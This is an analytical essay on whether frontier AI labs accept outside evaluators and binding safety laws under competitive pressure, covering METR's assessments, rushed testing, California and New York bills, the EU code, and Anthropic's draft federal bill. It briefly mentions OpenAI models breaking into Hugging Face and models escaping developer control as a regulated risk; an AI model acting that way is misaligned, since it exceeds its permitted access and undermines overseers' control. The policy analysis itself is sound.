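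METR published its first results from this deeper access on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Competition thus limited what Anthropic let outsiders publish, even though the company had let METR see the evidence. The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, but they also have a safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race faster. Readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which reason mattered more in a given case.

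METR still published an unwelcome finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's work had raised concern about AI systems that build their successors, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. Anthropic may not have minded, since Amodei has asked for rules on this himself.

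OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

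The four groups also have quite different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which seemed to Mowshowitz "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". None of the OpenAI assessments had been running for three weeks by early December, so it is too soon to judge them by their findings.

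### Is this a race to the top?

Amodei would expect rivals to copy a practice like this. In the Race to the Top, they do so to stop losing recruits, and sometimes customers and press attention, to the careful lab. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because each company responds to its own incentives without anyone organising it. He also expects rivals to use safety techniques that a careful lab publishes, and the public to oversee AI better when labs explain the risks in detail.

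In the two-lab example, the Race to the Top makes holding back alone less costly, but a rival will copy a practice only if the rewards exceed the cost. Suppose admitting evaluators would cost the rival $10 million a year, and refusing would cost it $20 million in lost recruits and customers. It will admit them. If a month's pause would cost it $1 billion, it will not pause to avoid losing $20 million. The Race to the Top should therefore work best for cheap practices, while the competition argument is mainly about expensive ones.

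The evaluator case partly supports Amodei. Anthropic acted first, its main rival promised the same day to match it, and both had outside evaluators working within about ten weeks. This required neither a law nor a contract between the labs.

It is less clear that Amodei's mechanism was responsible. Altman replied too quickly for recruits to have started turning OpenAI down over evaluators. He was also under unusual pressure, because the July incident had become a public scandal and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI. OpenAI tied its November programme to the White House accord instead of Altman's pledge, which suggests government pressure may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

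OpenAI's version was also weaker than Anthropic's offer. When labs compete for reputation, a rival can adopt the least demanding version that recruits and journalists can't tell from the original. Apollo's right to explain its restrictions publicly helps, because a lab gets less credit for a weak imitation if readers can see what evaluators were not allowed to do. Amodei's account depends on that kind of information reaching the people who choose between labs.

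### Cases of hurried testing

In other cases labs appear to have sped up under pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. Some testers had less than a week with o3, then OpenAI's next reasoning model, while one GPT-4 tester had six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

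Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It is a less convincing reason for giving outside experts less time, because they are supposed to find the dangers that the standard tests miss.

Three other cases in 2025 involved safety reports:

- Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model but regarded the release as experimental.
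- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report of its own. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results in the meantime.

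A late report doesn't prove that testing was rushed, since Google may well have finished its tests and not yet written them up. But a company usually delays the work it considers least urgent, and in these cases it released the product before the report. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, which removes the advantage of publishing late for every company the law covers.

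The evidence from 2026 is more ambiguous. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on a small set of tasks meant to quickly establish an upper limit on its capabilities, but the model did too well for them to do so. METR said it would need more hard tasks, so the limitation was partly in its own tests. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

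METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before the model's release. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. This was a good deal of information, but METR had to rely mainly on what the company told it, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose 10 days because of a rival, and it gave METR clearly better access six weeks later.

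If labs cut weeks from testing to release sooner, they must believe that a few weeks are valuable. That supports the argument that competition drives them. But they may be overestimating how much delay hurts them commercially, because the delays of 2026 were longer than the time some of these shortcuts would have saved, and they did no visible harm.

### Why the cost is still hard to measure

The record contains only a handful of pauses, which lasted days or weeks. A lab can make up for a two-week pause by working harder or using its chips more heavily afterwards, but it can't make up for a year in which its rivals have trained two new generations of models that way. Multiplying the losses from a two-week pause by 26 would therefore probably give far too low an estimate for a year.

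Anthropic and OpenAI were also among the leaders when they held back. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team with a clear lead can take more safety precautions than a team in a close race, so one would expect leaders to lose the least by holding back. These cases are therefore weak evidence about xAI or Meta, which might lose customers they had only just won.

The cost of holding back is hard to measure, mainly because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously in 2026. It might have grown faster if Mythos had gone on sale in April, or more slowly if criminals had then used the model in a major attack and customers had blamed Anthropic. Announcing that the model was too dangerous to sell may even have attracted customers.

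Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its six-week delay on 30 November. This is more direct evidence, because investors were reacting to a specific decision. An economist would still need to subtract the general movement in technology shares and check for other news about Anthropic that day. Even then, the result would show only what investors expected, and the delay will not end until January.

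Spending by customers who buy from several labs would be better evidence. Suppose a group of businesses spends equal amounts with two labs, and its spending at each grows by 25% in the eight weeks before one of them delays a model. During the next eight weeks, spending grows by 20% at the lab that is waiting and 30% at its rival. If nothing else changed, the delay moved about 5% of what the group was spending at each lab when the delay began. Spending in the months after the release would show whether the customers came back. This matters because a lab can withstand losing some sales for eight weeks, but the competition argument is that it may never catch up. Cloud companies that resell models from more than one lab already hold much of this data.

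To measure lost progress, researchers would need to know when each model finished training, passed its safety tests and went on sale, and when the lab had originally planned to release it. They could then separate delays for safety from delays caused by a chip shortage or a model that wasn't ready. Job offer records would help test the Race to the Top if they showed whether more candidates turned OpenAI down after Anthropic let METR's evaluators in, and whether the difference shrank once OpenAI had evaluators too. Evaluators already inside both companies could ask for these records, but would need the companies' permission to publish them.

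## Do labs accept binding rules once the obstacle is removed?

A statute that binds every lab in a market removes two of the four obstacles, competition and antitrust. A careful lab no longer loses customers to a careless one, because both must follow the same law, and labs that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other. A lab can still have honest reasons to oppose a particular statute, such as added legal exposure or an unworkable test of danger, but it should be able to name the clause it objects to. Legislators and regulators have offered several such rules since 2024, and many of the labs' replies are public.

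### SB 1047 in 2024

The strictest early proposal for binding rules was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener took through California's legislature in 2024. It applied to companies doing business in California whose models took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and the Attorney General could have sued developers that broke the ban.

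OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August but said it supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would help the US keep its advantage over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

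OpenAI's American rivals would have had the same duties, and a lab could not have escaped them by moving its headquarters to another state. A federal law would have been better because following one set of rules costs a company less than following fifty. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rule at that time.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to XM's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, a repost of a Reuters report. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill.

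In July Anthropic told the legislature that it did not support the bill "in its current form" and listed the changes that would win its support. It asked legislators to drop the plan for a new state regulator and the requirement that cloud companies identify their largest customers, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. It also asked them to remove penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk to public safety. Legislators accepted many of its requests and rejected many others. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

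Anthropic's response looked much more like an objection to a badly drafted bill than OpenAI's did. Anthropic named the provisions it disliked, proposed replacements, and changed its position when it got about half of what it wanted. But its most important amendment would have made the bill much less binding, because a lab that ignored its own safety protocol would have faced no penalty unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

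Two years later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had been cautious because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. An early law might therefore have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. This measurement argument fits Anthropic's 2024 request to replace rules that apply before an accident with penalties that apply after one. The liability argument does not fit, since a lab that mainly feared lawsuits would hardly have made that request.

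Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

### Weaker laws, more support

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It makes labs publish safety frameworks and follow them, but does not forbid the release of any model. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI lobbied against it, and TechCrunch reported that Meta did too. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators accommodated OpenAI slightly by allowing developers to report safety incidents under an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one.

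By August 2026 OpenAI wanted the same law to be stricter. It may have found that the law cost it little, or it may have wanted to look responsible after its models broke into Hugging Face. Its change of position also fits the competition argument, because a lab has less to fear from stricter rules once all its American rivals must follow them too.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest clause before it was final. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said then that the company had not taken an official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. The final version closely follows California's SB 53 and omits this ban. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now lists the Act, along with SB 53 and Illinois's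 SB 315, among the laws the company helped to pass. OpenAI also welcomed the Act when Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025.

In Europe, the labs had to decide whether to sign a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, which already bound them. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies, but a lab that refuses still has the same legal duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

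Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, though Google warned that European rules might slow AI down. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation.

Meta could reasonably complain that the code went beyond the Act, but uncertainty is a weak reason to refuse a document setting out what the regulator expects. If Meta objected to the copyright rules, it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. xAI's partial signature is better evidence of good faith on safety than it may look, because xAI didn't use its objections to the other parts as an excuse to reject the safety chapter.

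Even the safety chapter leaves labs considerable freedom. A signatory may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for that. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, but can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

| Rule | Obstacle removed | Labs' positions | Reasons given | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Competition among labs doing business in California; antitrust | OpenAI opposed; Google and Meta raised concerns; Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments | OpenAI: a federal matter. Meta: bad for California. Anthropic: early rules might miss the real risks | Vetoed |
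| SB 53 (2025) | The same | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Meta against, though OpenAI later wanted more | OpenAI: federal or European commitments should count instead | Labs must follow frameworks they write themselves; no ban on any release |
| RAISE Act (2025–26) | The same, for New York | Anthropic undecided on the strict version; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law | Anthropic's Clark: too broad, and a risk to smaller companies | Ban on unreasonably risky releases removed |
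| EU code (2025) | Competition within Europe; doubt about how to comply | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed; xAI signed the safety chapter; Meta refused | Meta: legal uncertainty and overreach. xAI: the other chapters harm innovation | Labs set their own criteria for acceptable risk |

In the American cases, the labs became more supportive as legislators removed the power to stop a release. This looks bad for the labs, but there are two possible explanations. They may have been willing to accept paperwork but never a veto, or they may have thought a veto premature in 2024 because nobody could yet tell which models should be blocked. Amodei himself asked for a veto in 2026, which made it possible to check which explanation was right.

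### Anthropic's request and Anthropic's draft

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and wrote that regulators should block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test each model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could act if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond" anything Washington was seriously considering.

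In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had released with the June essay (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But the draft was considerably weaker than the essay on the power to stop a model.

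*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if the danger were foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

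The table compares the draft with Amodei's essays and with the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill before Congress.

| | Amodei, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Licensed organisations | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
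| Who stops a model | The government | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| What it can stop | Release | Development, release or internal use | Release or use | Release, and internal training or use |

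The text Anthropic gave to lawmakers was thus weaker than what its chief executive asked for in public both before and after.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model already on sale and concludes that it gives real help with a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model after finding in writing that the risk is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which would then have to prepare its own case and file it in court. The model would stay on sale until a judge ruled against it. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

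Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Labs could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors, with no licensing standards, to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits they can.

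The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. A case like the one Public Citizen and three other groups filed in November would presumably have failed immediately. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on security and automated AI research.

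Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that lawmakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the section on state laws, whose wording he called "not precise enough". He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

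Cimino had compared the court process to emergency action on workplace hazards, but Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he noted that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, which he saw as shutting the hazard down first and arguing later. He wanted the government to treat dangerous models the same way, because some mistakes with frontier AI could not be undone.

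Mowshowitz added that the federal government had already done that with Claude Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". That experience gives Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge between itself and the administration. Hashim also thought the draft looked like it came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted.

Fear of political abuse explains at most part of the draft. It might justify involving a court, but it doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves, which gives no protection against an arbitrary official. It also doesn't justify telling the judge to consider only one side of the harm. A lab worried only about abuse should be willing to let Commerce suspend a model for, say, ten days, after which sales could resume unless a judge extended the suspension. Cimino's reply doesn't rule that out, so Anthropic could still accept it.

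In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft is weaker evidence about his own sincerity than critics assumed. It is still evidence about Anthropic, because members of Congress negotiate with a company's lobbyists and may reasonably treat the lobbyists' text as what the company will accept.

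### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September asked much less of the labs. It called for internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside audit, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

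No outside body can enforce the accord, which created no new legal requirements, though the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps act against a company that lied to customers about following it. A company can choose a lenient auditor. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own board decides whether the fix is good enough, and the company does not have to stop work in the meantime.

The accord is a poor test of the labs' sincerity, because President Trump did not offer them anything stricter to sign. Their comments afterwards are slightly more informative. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering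 whether to give the accord legal force. A signatory that wanted binding rules could publicly ask for this.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Each company can decide when testing is appropriate, so it would be almost impossible to show that one had broken its promise. Google and Meta therefore avoided very little by not signing.

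### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei said a federal law should include risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier AI development in general. The law would let the government block a release or stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

Amodei also left the states much more freedom than Anthropic's October draft had. He wrote that federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Cimino had said that the October draft also preserved liability under state common law. A lab that mainly feared lawsuits would probably ask for protection from them in return for accepting regulation.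 Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed with Amodei on both state freedom and liability.

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates, all with wide uncertainty, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The second milestone is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

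| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to the second milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By comparison, the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this estimate was somewhat low. Anthropic's other research continues during that time, which may also help explain why the company could accept the delay.

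The estimates for the legal wait assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into five upgrades and arguing that none was significant. An agency with authority to define "significantly", and to count small upgrades together, could prevent this.

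The AI Futures Project supported the first three principles and agreed that government should be able to block models, but mainly objected that the plan is too weak. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. It would also rather cap the computing power labs use for AI research than block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, because blocking them would depend on disputed judgements about risk.

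Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic's ambitions. He argued that getting rivals to copy a company's standards is not worth speeding up the race if those standards are still "woefully inadequate". Both criticisms are about whether the rules would be enough, and Amodei could be wrong about that even if he sincerely wants them.

### Washington's resistance

The labs have asked for federal rules from a government that has mostly opposed such rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the ban, which annoyed White House officials. Quartz quotes Amodei calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard instead. The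 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Sacks attacked Anthropic's calls for regulation that October. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, responded by stressing how much the company and the administration agreed on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) notes that he mentioned his praise for several of Trump's executive orders. Anthropic evidently thought that its support for regulation was losing it goodwill in Washington. Its lobbying against the moratorium is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a friendly statement about a popular bill would be.

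Federal resistance also lowers the expected cost to a lab of asking for strict laws. Suppose a law would cost a lab $2 billion. If Congress has almost no interest in it, the lab's endorsement might raise the chance of passage from 1% to 2%, at an expected cost of $20 million. If Congress is closely divided, the same endorsement might raise the chance from 40% to 55%, at an expected cost of $300 million. An endorsement is therefore stronger evidence that a lab would accept binding rules when the law might actually pass. Most of the labs' requests in 2026 came when passage looked unlikely.

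That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may be unreceptive.

### A bad draft or an excuse?

A company that a bill would regulate may notice mistakes that the bill's sponsors missed. Anthropic's 2024 concerns about SB 1047 were reasonable given how little anyone then knew about testing. Observers would be wrong to treat every objection as evasion, partly because labs would then have no reason to explain a draft's flaws.

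The best evidence of whether a lab would accept a binding rule is what it offers in place of the clause it rejects. For example, a lab might think that a clause letting an agency suspend a model for up to 30 days invites abuse. It could propose a ten-day suspension with a hearing on the third day, which would still let the agency act before the harm occurred. If it instead proposes that the agency "may consult the developer about appropriate measures", its amendment removes the agency's power to suspend the model while appearing to improve the clause.

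How a lab responds after legislators accept its changes also matters. Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047 when it got about half the changes it wanted, but stopped short of clearly endorsing the bill. A lab probably dislikes being bound if it raises a new objection each time legislators deal with the old one, or if it opposes every state bill by arguing that Congress should act and then opposes the bill in Congress.

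By these standards, Anthropic has the best record of the large labs, though the October draft is the main evidence against it. Anthropic's promised rewrite will be more informative than another essay because readers can compare it line by line with Amodei's five principles. OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 partly because it wanted federal rules, and has since asked for stricter ones. If the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote, OpenAI will have to say whether this is the federal law it wanted. Meta has the weakest record. It opposed both California bills and refused even the safety chapter of the European code.
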